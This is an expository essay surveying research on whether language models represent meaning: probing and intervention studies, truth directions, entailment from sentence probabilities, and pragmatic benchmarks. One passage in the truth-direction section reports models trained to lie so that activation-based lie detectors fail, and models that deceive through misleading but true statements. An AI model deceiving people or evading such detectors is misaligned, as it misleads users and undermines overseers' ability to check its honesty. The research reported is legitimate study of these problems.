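As a transformer processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token and revises the list at every layer. Researchers train a probe, like those in the study by Wu and colleagues, to read some fact from these activations, such as whether a chest in a story is empty. They run the network on thousands of versions of the story, some that end with the chest empty and others with it full, and record the activations. They label which activations go with an empty chest, train the probe on them, and test it on new stories. The simplest probes are linear, so they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. This measures how far the activations lie along one direction.

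A probe's high score can mislead in two ways. A more powerful probe may compute the fact from a record of the words in the activations, even if the network did not. The activations may also contain a fact that the network never uses. For example, they probably reveal whether the third word of the story begins with "t", which rarely matters for predicting the next word.

Researchers use interventions to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. For example, they change the activations to ones that go with an empty chest, let the network finish its calculation, and see whether it stops writing sentences in which someone takes an apple out. If it does, the network was using what they changed. A probe alone cannot establish this, because it never affects the output.

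### Beakers and chests

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied BART and T5, two networks trained to restore missing pieces of ordinary text, a task closely related to next-token prediction. The researchers trained them further to continue two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts are transcripts of a text adventure game. Both often leave changes unstated. For example, picking up a key may empty a chest, but the transcript may include only "You pick up the key", with no mention of the chest.

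The probe had to recover what the text implied about each object at the end. These implications were modelled as the set of situations that the text leaves open, much like Stalnaker's context set. A statement counts as true if it holds in all of those situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise.

| What the linear probe read, or the guess | Beakers right | Whole Alchemy states right | TextWorld objects and pairs right | Whole TextWorld states right |
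|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with both kinds of training | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5 with ordinary text only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Network trained on these texts only | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess: nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess: the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

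Training on ordinary text contributed more than training on the stories. The absolute results are modest. In Alchemy, the best probe beat an untrained network by only about ten points per beaker and rarely got every beaker right, although most people would find the task very simple.

For the intervention, the researchers wrote pairs of Alchemy texts that began with the same beakers. One text ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. In the activations for the first text, they replaced the part for the second beaker with the corresponding part from the other text. Neither text described two empty beakers, but a network that used these activations as a record of the contents should treat both as empty. T5's next instruction made sense for two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two sets of unaltered activations.

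### A board the network never saw

A board game allows a stricter test, because the moves fix the position exactly. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares. The network was given neither the board nor the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation does not explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when one of the four possible opening moves was chosen and every game that began with it was removed from the training data.

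A nonlinear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well (0.06 against 2.59) for boards that no legal game can produce, where the network cannot have relied on remembering how earlier games continued.

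Earlier linear probes for the board state had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that those probes had used the wrong categories by labelling discs by colour. The network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, so the same black disc switches category every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was 99.6% accurate, and adding a vector to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier method. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information. Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the board state. More of the empty squares are legal moves by then, so the network may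 not need the full board state to predict them.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%, compared with 22% to 37% for models trained on championship games, of which there were only about 140,000. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the results worse.

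Yuan and Søgaard also aligned the activations of different models using a linear map fitted without matched examples. They report accuracy of up to 99% and present this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. The result is good evidence that different networks learn much the same structure from the same games. But the map runs between networks trained only on moves, so it does not connect any of them to a board.

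### Programs under altered rules

Programs are closer to language than lists of moves are, because each command has a meaning, which is what it does when it runs. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Each of their 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of grids, from before and after a program ran, followed by the program. They trained a network with 350 million parameters to predict the next token. For 92.4% of new sets of grids, it wrote a program that worked on all five pairs.

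Jin and Rinard trained probes to read a robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the activations of a network as it wrote programs for the robot. The network's training texts never showed where the robot was partway through a program. In the second half of training, the probes' scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

The activations might still have held only a list of the commands so far, with the probe learning to run them itself. In that case, a probe could learn different rules just as easily. The researchers tested this by keeping the commands and activations the same but changing what the commands meant. In one version, they swapped left and right turns. In the other, which they called adversarial, every command had the effect of a different one, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. They calculated where the robot would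 have gone under the new rules and trained new probes to predict that.

| Probe | Original rules | Turns swapped | Adversarial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The lower scores under altered rules are evidence that the network itself tracks the robot under the real ones. How low they are doesn't measure how much the network encodes, because a probe could also read the real path from the activations and convert it to the new one, which is fairly easy when the new path is a mirror image. The method, which Jin and Rinard call an intervention, changed the probe's task and left the network's activations alone. The experiment therefore separates what the network learned from what the probe learned, but it doesn't show that the network uses what it encodes. The result counts against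 Bender and Koller's condition that a developer must equip a learner to interpret tests, because nobody had equipped this network to do so.

### The search for a truth direction

The beakers, boards and robots in these studies exist only in text. Other researchers have asked whether networks also represent statements as true or false of the actual world. There is some reason to expect that they do, because a predictor that can distinguish reliable passages from unreliable ones has a lower loss if it also encodes the correct answers.

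Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a marker without telling the probe which statements were true. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtracted the average activations of each group to remove traces of the two words themselves. They then searched for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with the lowest value of

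[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. It is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5. Across five models and ten datasets, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When wrong answers were added to the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall. Most of the other models' own answers did not become less accurate with these prompts.

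The formula can also fit properties other than truth. "Most people believe this" tends to switch between a statement and its negation too, so a direction that tracked popular belief could score just as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but that the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the method of Burns and colleagues and a 2023 method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that used labelled statements. They found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, for instance, failed on statements containing "not". They also argued that such methods would probably fail even if language models had beliefs. They did not deny that models could have beliefs,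 and in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the forum version of the paper, they reject several arguments that models cannot.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered part of this objection with simpler statements and better controls. They tested Llama 2 models on sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and their negations. Negation helps separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. In some layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false plain statements was roughly at right angles to the one for negated statements, which helps explain why the earlier probes failed. Training probes on both kinds of statement improved the results. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of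 numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance on statements where likely text tended to be false.

In an intervention from the same study, the researchers subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, and added the difference to the activations for a false statement about Spanish. The intervention scored 0.85 on the 13-billion-parameter model, where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls the false statement true as confidently as it does a real truth. But a direction taken from merely likely text scored 0.70. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 for these Spanish sentences, so the intervention is much less decisive than the probes. The statements were also uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark accept that their study cannot distinguish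 "true" from "commonly believed".

More recent tests suggest that the directions depend heavily on the setting. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), information that a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can later be represented as non-factual, and vice versa, while general knowledge unrelated to the conversation mostly does not change. One explanation is that the direction tracks what is true within the conversation, much as a reader tracks what is true within a novel. For *Did you lie*, a study of lie detectors, researchers trained 13 models to state the opposite of what the models appeared to believe. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie.

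Even a perfect truth direction would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive people with statements that are misleading but not false. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke", knowing that all of them do, misleads through the implicature that some don't. A detector of false sentences would miss this because the sentence is true.

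In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from a model's answers, without using its activations, and test whether it predicts the model's answers to new prompts. It predicts them well for highly capable models, and predictability broadly rises with capability. This supports treating beliefs as a useful description of what models do, wherever in the network those beliefs may be.

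### Training on groups of synonyms

Next-token prediction penalises a model for expecting "mom" where the author wrote "mother". A model that gives "mother" a probability of 0.6 and "mom" 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.51 if the text has "mother" and 2.30 if it has "mom". If this hinders learning meaning, a target that accepts either word should help.

Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, gave Llama-3-8B further training on roughly 8,000 sentences at a time, with alternatives for the nouns. They report that this beat further next-token training on seven classification tests, but the individual scores are erratic. On an entailment test with three possible answers, several of the new versions scored between 33% and 37%, about as well as guessing, while the next-token versions scored between 76% and 87%. The groups of words were also loose, with "pie" and "cookie" among the "synonyms"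 of "cake". The researchers count it as a success that their models continued "This word has appeared in 53" with a mixture of "searches", "articles", "episodes" and "cases", although these continuations have different truth conditions.

In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) ran a more careful test on nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each noun, verb or adjective, they took the model's 100 most likely next words and kept those that the model represented similarly in that context, or those that its chat version judged interchangeable. The new penalty was the negative logarithm of the group's total probability. In the example above, it is −log 0.7, or 0.36, whichever word the author used.

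The models' internal representations of sentences then matched human judgments of similarity better, and the models did better on multiple-choice science questions. Random groups of words did not produce the same gains, so the meanings mattered. The models did not improve on commonsense questions and became slightly worse at predicting text overall.

These gains suggest that single-token targets leave a network's representations less well organised by meaning than they could be. The models still seem to learn which words are interchangeable, since the groups came from their own predictions. Accepting any synonym also has a drawback, because people choose between "mom" and "mother" partly according to whom they are addressing. The usual objective rewards a model for learning that, though neither objective rewards truth.

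### From a decoded state to truth conditions

A decoded state describes one situation, whereas truth conditions cover every possible situation. If a probe finds that the chest is empty at the end of a story, that is evidence that the network followed that story. Knowing the truth conditions of "The chest is empty" would also involve judging the sentence correctly in unfamiliar situations and combining it with "not", "if" and "every". The impossible Othello boards are some evidence of this generality, since the network applied the rules to positions that could not have appeared in its training. But the board has only 64 squares, and Li, Nye and Andreas point out that their stories contain only a few objects and no interesting quantification.

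The researchers also supply the labels. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees and renaming the squares to match would leave the rules and the set of legal games unchanged, so the network cannot learn from the transcripts which corner is which. Richer worlds are less symmetrical, and structure alone can determine more of the labels there. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) describe an experiment that matched a vision model to a language model without any paired examples, then sorted images into ten named categories with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. They doubt that such matches reveal the basic structure of reality, because the pictures and the texts both come from humans living on Earth.

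The Othello results also depend on the fact that a list of moves fully determines the board. Ordinary language lacks this property, since a sentence about rain in Lagos does not determine the weather there. A network could track the situation a text describes perfectly and still be unable to determine whether the description is true.

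## Recovering entailment from sentence probabilities, 2022 to 2024

Besides probing the inside of a network, researchers can look for meaning in its output, since a language model gives a probability to every sentence that might follow another. In 2022, Merrill and colleagues argued that these probabilities can reveal which sentences entail which, provided that the people who wrote the training text were trying to communicate well. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I have two cats". Hardly anyone follows this with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a likelier continuation, because it is consistent with the first sentence and tells the reader something new. A model that predicts such continuations well may have to learn some of the semantic relations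 behind them.

The 2021 proof let the learner ask an oracle which expressions have the same value. The 2022 proofs use no oracle, only the text itself and a theory of how people choose what to write.

### Speakers who say true things at random

Merrill and colleagues start with an unrealistically simple writer. A text is a series of whole sentences followed by an end mark, $. The writer has beliefs w, which amount to a possible world, and at each step picks a sentence at random from all those that are true in w. The end mark counts as a sentence that is true in every world, so it is always available. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with x and then y, averaged over the beliefs that writers might have. The theorem states that

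x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx).

The proof takes a few lines. Let n(w) be the number of sentences that are true in w, including the end mark. A writer with beliefs w writes x and then y with probability 1/n(w)² if both are true in w, and otherwise never does. The same writer writes x twice with probability 1/n(w)² if x is true in w. These two probabilities differ only in worlds where x is true and y is false, so

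p(xx) − p(xy) = Σ p(w)/n(w)², summed over the worlds where x is true and y is false.

Every term in the sum is positive, so the difference is zero only if there are no such worlds, which is what it means for x to entail y.

Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, in which Mary has no cat, one cat or two cats. The only sentences are a ("Mary has a cat"), b ("Mary has two cats") and the end mark. In the two-cat world all three are true, so the writer picks each with probability 1/3, and this world contributes 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 to p(ab).

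| World | True sentences | p(aa) | p(ab) | p(ba) | p(bb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cat | $ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One cat | a, $ | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two cats | a, b, $ | 1/27 | 1/27 | 1/27 | 1/27 |
| Total | | 13/108 | 4/108 | 1/27 | 1/27 |

Having two cats entails having a cat, since p(ba) = p(bb), but having a cat does not entail having two, since p(ab) is smaller than p(aa). The gap of 9/108 comes entirely from the one-cat world, where a is true and b is false. Someone could work out both results from the texts' probabilities alone, without knowing what a cat is or what any particular writer believed.

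### Speakers who want to inform

Real writers do not pick true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues borrowed a better description of them from the rational speech acts model, which Noah Goodman and Michael Frank developed to turn Grice's reasoning into arithmetic. The model starts with a literal listener, who takes a sentence at face value and rules out the worlds in which it is false. A speaker who knows the actual world then favours sentences that would make this listener more confident of that world and that take little effort to say. A pragmatic listener infers the world from the speaker's choice. Suppose the listener knows that either only Ann smokes or both Ann and Ben do, and the speaker can say "some athletes smoke" or "all athletes smoke". After "some", the literal listener gives each world a probability of 1/2, and after "all" gives the both-smoke world a probability of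 1. If only Ann smokes, the speaker has to say "some". If both smoke, the speaker weighs "some" at 1/2 and "all" at 1, and so says "some" a third of the time. The pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives a probability of 3/4 to the world where only Ann smokes and 1/4 to the other. *Formalizing Formal Semantics* (2026) proves the same two values by exact arithmetic, for a listener who starts with no preference between worlds. In this model, the scalar implicature from "some" to "not all" is therefore probable but not certain.

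Merrill and colleagues use only the literal listener and the speaker. Their Gricean speaker, having said x, says y next with a probability proportional to

exp(α · I(y | x; w) − c(y)).

I(y | x; w) is the information that y gives about w to a listener who has already heard x, and α sets how much the speaker cares about informing. The cost c(y) is higher for longer or more complicated sentences. Redundant sentences have zero information, and false ones have negative information, so the speaker tends to avoid both. For such speakers the condition for entailment becomes

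p(xy)/p(x$) = p(yy)/p(y$).

If x entails y, a listener who has heard x learns nothing from either y or the end mark, $. The speaker chooses between them on cost alone, so the left-hand side is exp(c($) − c(y)). Every sentence entails itself, so the right-hand side has the same value. Dividing the left-hand side by the right removes the cost of y, which someone with only the text could not otherwise know.

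The cat example works here too. If all costs are zero, α is 1, and the listener initially treats the three worlds as equally likely, then p(ba)/p(b$) and p(aa)/p(a$) are both 1, as they should be if two cats entail a cat. In the other direction, p(ab)/p(a$) is 10/27 while p(bb)/p(b$) is 1, so the condition fails and there is no entailment.

The Gricean speaker is still considerably idealised. The listener takes in every sentence completely, so the speaker never has a reason to repeat anything. A sentence takes the same effort to produce whatever came before it. The speaker wants to convey as much as possible about w, whereas real speakers are usually answering a particular question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists speakers' often having other goals among the problems for Grice's theory and its successors, and many writers in a corpus want to sell, amuse or deceive.

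The Gricean condition is also weaker than the original theorem stated. Entailed pairs always satisfy the equation, but according to an erratum, which Merrill and colleagues summarise in the 2024 paper, so do some rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other. When x is true and y is false, the speaker doesn't add y, which lowers p(xy). When both are true, y gives new information, which raises p(xy). If the two effects cancel, the equation holds without entailment. The simpler theorem about random truthful speakers does not have this problem, because those speakers are not rewarded for giving new information.

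Merrill and colleagues also proved a much more general result in 2022. They showed that the probabilities of texts determine entailments if any two languages with different entailments would lead speakers to give at least one text a different probability. This condition is very weak, since it requires only that meaning affects what people write in some way. But the proof gives no procedure for recovering the entailments, and there may be no practical one, or none at all. So although an ideal predictor would encode entailments under this condition, it remains open what anyone could learn from a real predictor.

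### How much text the test needs

The theorems use probabilities from the ideal distribution. The most direct way to estimate these is to count how often each pair of sentences occurs in a corpus, but this soon becomes impractical because long sentences are so rare. Merrill and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the test would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, which they compare to the amount of text used to train GPT-3, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. The estimate assumes that each additional word makes a sentence about 21 times less probable and therefore multiplies the text needed by 21.

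A language model can assign a probability to a sentence it has never seen, which should reduce the amount of text needed to detect entailment. Merrill and colleagues tested this on artificial text from a simulated Gricean speaker with three worlds and seven possible utterances, one for each non-empty set of worlds. They compared plain counts with a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the two before it, using up to ten million texts. With both methods, entailed pairs scored much closer to zero on average than other pairs. The trigram model separated the two groups better and worked better on long texts.

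They were less hopeful about neural networks trained on real text. The test depends on p(yy), the probability that somebody writes the same sentence twice in a row. This rarely happens, so a badly wrong estimate adds almost nothing to the training loss, and training does little to correct it. Transformers also tend to copy from their context. In *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), for example, a 70-million-parameter Pythia model continued "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or" with a second "Germany". *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if every token of a sentence becomes more probable once it has appeared in the context, the increases add up over the whole sentence. The model's estimate of p(yy) may then be far too high.

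The theorems also require a model to distinguish sentences that are false in a given world from ones that are merely rare. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models' predictions do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones.

### The test on real models

The 2024 study tried the test on real models anyway. Merrill, Wu and their co-authors took pairs of English sentences that people had already labelled for entailment, and computed a score for each pair:

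score = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$).

This is the Gricean condition in logarithms, so a score of zero should indicate entailment. The models were GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1, Vicuna, Llama 2 and the chat version of Llama 2, each in its smallest and largest public size. Most of the pairs came from four crowdsourced collections: RTE (2,490 pairs), MNLI (392,702), WaNLI (102,885) and ANLI (100,459). The researchers also generated smaller sets from templates to test particular constructions. In one, "Liam baked Noah a cake" entails "Liam baked a cake" but not "Liam baked Noah".

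The researchers measured success by ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that the test correctly ranks a randomly chosen entailed pair against a randomly chosen non-entailed pair. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect test gives 100. ROC-AUC does not require a cut-off, which matters because real scores are hardly ever exactly zero.

Scores from the largest Llama 2 separated entailed pairs from the rest on all four crowd-worker collections, clearly but imperfectly. They beat both guessing and a baseline that used only sentence lengths. Entailed continuations had higher scores than the others. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected entailed continuations to be redundant and therefore less likely. They had to flip the sign of the test to get results above 50.

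With the flipped test, models that were better at predicting ordinary web text had higher ROC-AUC on the crowd-worker collections. ROC-AUC also rose throughout the training of Pythia-12b, a model whose developers saved copies at many stages. It rose sharply on RTE, MNLI and WaNLI at about the same point, after around a billion tokens. So models acquire whatever the flipped test measures from next-token prediction alone.

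Results on the template sets were less uniform. The flipped test also worked better for passives, for "all" and "some", and for sentences like the one about the cake. The original direction was right for "and" and "or". After "I saw James", the models gave "I saw James and Olivia", which adds information, a higher probability than "I saw James or Olivia", which the first sentence entails. Sentences with numbers, such as "at least two of the crops failed", also mostly followed the original direction. These sets are easier to pass without tracking entailment. For instance, "Liam baked Noah" is odd after any sentence, so a model may give it a low probability for that reason alone.

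The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict the labels from the four logarithms alone. On the crowd-worker collections, the learned weights agreed with the flipped test. The weights on p(yy) and p(y$) were smaller than the other two, which fits the suspicion that transformers overestimate repetition.

The reversal makes the result harder to interpret. Sentences that share words and a topic normally make each other more likely, so only some sensitivity to redundancy could have made entailed continuations less likely. They were instead more likely, which relatedness alone might explain. "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France" are about the same person and the same place, so a model that had learned only that related sentences occur together would also give the second a high probability after the first. A baseline that uses only sentence lengths does not rule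 this out. Merrill and colleagues themselves mention that systematic errors by the models could produce the flipped pattern, regardless of what people actually write.

### How redundant people are

They favored human redundancy as the explanation and looked for examples in six collections of text. They took runs of six consecutive sentences and used two trained classifiers to decide whether the first five entailed the sixth. They kept the cases where both classifiers agreed, then removed mistakes by hand. One rejected case described a motoring club as having "around 230,000" members, then as having over 230,000 in the sentence that followed.

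The share of sentences that survived was 0.24% in Wikipedia, 0.27% in books, 0.38% in Reuters news, 0.50% in Yelp reviews, 0.82% in Yahoo answers and 1.88% in Multi-News, a collection of news articles. If every redundant sentence had just one alternative of the same length that conveyed 10 nats of information, a Gricean speaker would choose the redundant sentence at most e⁻¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.005%, which the paper rounds down to 0.001%. (A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. By Claude Shannon's lowest estimate, a sentence of 30 characters contains about 12 nats.) Even using the higher figure, people are redundant at least fifty times as often as Gricean speakers would be.

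About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated something already stated. One Yelp reviewer complained that a beer came with a lemon in it, then added that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions that readers could have worked out themselves. After several sentences about watery oysters with the wrong taste, a reviewer called them fairly disappointing. A Wikipedia article used two premises about a fossil reptile to rule out one group of animals, then stated which group the reptile probably belonged to.

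Speakers have reason to repeat themselves if listeners sometimes miss things. The researchers modelled speakers who allow for this, and showed that repeating x many times in the test should cancel the effect and restore the original direction. Instead, with five repetitions the flipped test worked better than before. Much of the gain also appeared when blank spaces replaced the repeated sentences, so the extra tokens had probably just given the models more room for computation.

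Their other proposal is that explanations make conclusions easier to take in. If hearing x reduces the cost of processing y by Δ(x, y), the score becomes

score = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y),

where E(x, y) is what the score would be for a Gricean speaker, namely zero for entailed pairs. Premises often explain what they entail, so a large Δ(x, y) could push the scores of entailed pairs above the rest. It would also explain the exception for "or", since a sentence about James does nothing to prepare a reader for Olivia. The researchers tested one consequence by inserting irrelevant sentences. With "James lives in Tokyo" placed between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France", the preparation should be weaker and the score lower. This happened in all the largest models, but inconsistently in the smaller ones, and the researchers call the evidence weak. The account also has no independent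 way of measuring Δ, which makes it easy to fit to almost any result.

The reversal may also not need a special explanation. The Gricean condition requires only that entailed pairs score zero, so other pairs may score higher or lower. For speakers who pick true sentences at random, p(xy) cannot exceed p(xx), so entailed continuations always have the highest scores, as they did in the 2024 results. The same can happen with Gricean speakers. In the cat example with costs of zero, "Mary has a cat. Mary has a cat." has a probability of 27/220 and "Mary has a cat. Mary has two cats." only 10/220. A speaker who believes that Mary has two cats does prefer to say so, but most people who begin with "Mary has a cat" believe that she has only one. Any particular piece of new information is true for only some honest speakers, while all of them can add a redundant sentence. The high rate of redundancy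 in the corpora is good evidence against the Gricean speaker as a description of people, but the reversed test is much weaker evidence against it.

### Later tests of informativeness

People usually read predictable words faster, but readers told that Mary is a surprising person find it easier to read that she digs a hole with a fork than that she uses a shovel. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested whether next-word probabilities show this reversal in nine models from the Llama and Qwen families. Calling Mary surprising rather than boring made "fork" more probable, but "shovel" remained far more probable than "fork" in every kind of context tested. Many strange tools would suit a surprising person, so the probability of something strange is divided among all of them, while the ordinary option is a single word. As this explanation predicts, the models' completions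 became more varied and less typical when they completed the sentences freely. Liu and colleagues also asked reasoning models for explicit judgments, which favoured the informative option only when the context contained an explicit cue such as "surprising". A reader's expectation of something newsworthy therefore need not make any particular newsworthy word more probable than the ordinary one.

Models do penalise some redundancy. Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025), in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, adapted a test for children in which one of two answers breaks a maxim. Asked about a best friend, one speaker adds that John goes to the same school, while the other adds that Peter wears clothes. The researchers counted how often a model gave the better answer a higher probability. On pairs that tested redundancy, models trained on fewer than 10 million tokens averaged 47%, slightly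 below chance, and models trained on up to 100 million averaged 59%. OLMo-1B, trained on 3 trillion tokens, reached 83%, compared with 78% for the eight children in the original study. The larger model had evidently learned something about which details are worth mentioning, but part of its success may simply reflect how rarely anyone writes that a friend wears clothes. "Peter wears clothes" is also redundant because everybody knows that people wear clothes, not because it strictly follows from his being someone's best friend.

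Another approach avoids the repeated sentence. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023) represents a sentence by the probabilities a model assigns to its possible continuations. Two sentences are similar in meaning if the same continuations are likely after both. Unlike the distance between two word vectors, this comparison can be asymmetric, so it can represent the fact that "Mary has two cats" entails "Mary has a cat" but not the reverse. On standard tests of sentence similarity, the method outperformed comparable methods that used the same models without further training or special prompts. However, similarity is an easier target than entailment because it doesn't depend on the order of the two sentences.

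### Entailment and the inferentialist view of meaning

How much it would matter to recover entailment depends on what meaning is. Inferentialists, most prominently Robert Brandom, hold that the meaning of a sentence is its role in reasoning. To understand "Mary has a cat" is to know what would justify saying it, what else it commits a speaker to, and what it rules out. On this view, a system that had completely mastered those relations would need no further link between words and cats. Bender and Koller's argument would then fail for at least part of language, because the relations that make up meaning would hold largely between sentences. The 2022 theorems show how the statistics of text can contain such relations.

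The 2024 results fall far short of that mastery. The test ranks labelled pairs better than chance, whereas an inferentialist would want a model to master the inferences of an unlimited number of sentences, including inferences with several premises. The researchers also needed the labels to discover whether a high or low score indicated entailment, so the probabilities alone did not identify the entailments. The researchers, not the model, combined the four probabilities into a score. For Brandom, making an assertion means taking responsibility for its consequences and being ready to give reasons for it. A model could have a high ROC-AUC and still output "Mary has two cats" followed by "Mary has no cats."

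Even a perfect version of the test could not separate meaning from shared belief. In the theorems, x entails y when no writer has beliefs that make x true and y false. If every writer believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, then "The letter came from Australia's capital" would count as entailing "The letter came from Canberra", although the capital might have been elsewhere. Formal semanticists would call this a mistake, since the inference depends on geography as well as on the meanings of the words. An inferentialist can more easily accept it, because Brandom counts inferences that depend on subject matter, not just logical form, as part of what words mean. But the test would also accept inferences based on an error that every writer shared, such as taking Sydney for the capital.

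If meaning is truth conditions, a full table of entailments would show which sentences are true in the same worlds, but not which worlds those are. As with the rotated Othello board, replacing "cat" with "dog" throughout the three-world example would leave every probability unchanged. Besides inference between sentences, Brandom's own account includes moves from perception to language and from language to action. Seeing a cat can entitle someone to say that there is one, and promising to feed it should lead them to feed it. These moves leave traces in what people write, but a learner that has only the text never makes them.

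## Tests of implied and presupposed meaning since 2022

Much of what people convey is not entailed by their words. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) give the example of Esther, who asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" He replies, "I have to work." Most people would take his reply as a no, but it doesn't entail that he will stay away, since he could come after work.

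Researchers use four main methods to test whether models can interpret such replies. They offer a model several interpretations to choose from, compare the probabilities it gives to two versions of a text, have it rate someone else's utterance, or have it write an appropriate utterance.

Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) used multiple-choice questions in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. In one question, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points to a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The model has to choose what she might be trying to convey.

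| Answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| She wants Nate to take the garbage out. | intended meaning |
| She wants to know Nate's plans. | literal reading |
| She wants Nate to bring his friends over. | loosely associated with the story |
| She wants Nate to spend more time with the family. | shares words with the story |

The labels help explain a model's mistakes. A model that picks the second answer has taken the words literally and missed the request, while one that picks the third or fourth may only be matching vocabulary.

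Ruis and colleagues instead compared the probabilities a model gave to two versions of each exchange, one ending with "which means yes" and the other with "which means no". They counted the model as correct if it gave the right version a higher probability. This method suits base models, which often don't follow instructions, but it works only for replies that amount to a yes or a no. If Esther asks to borrow a stapler and Juan says, "Here's the key to my office", he conveys not only that she may use it, but also that it is in his office and that the office is locked.

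### The first scores

Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 exchanges, each in six wordings. Some models had undergone instruction tuning, a form of post-training on written requests paired with good responses. Random guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, base | 57.7% | 68.7% |
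| Cohere, 52 billion parameters, base | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Cohere, 52 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

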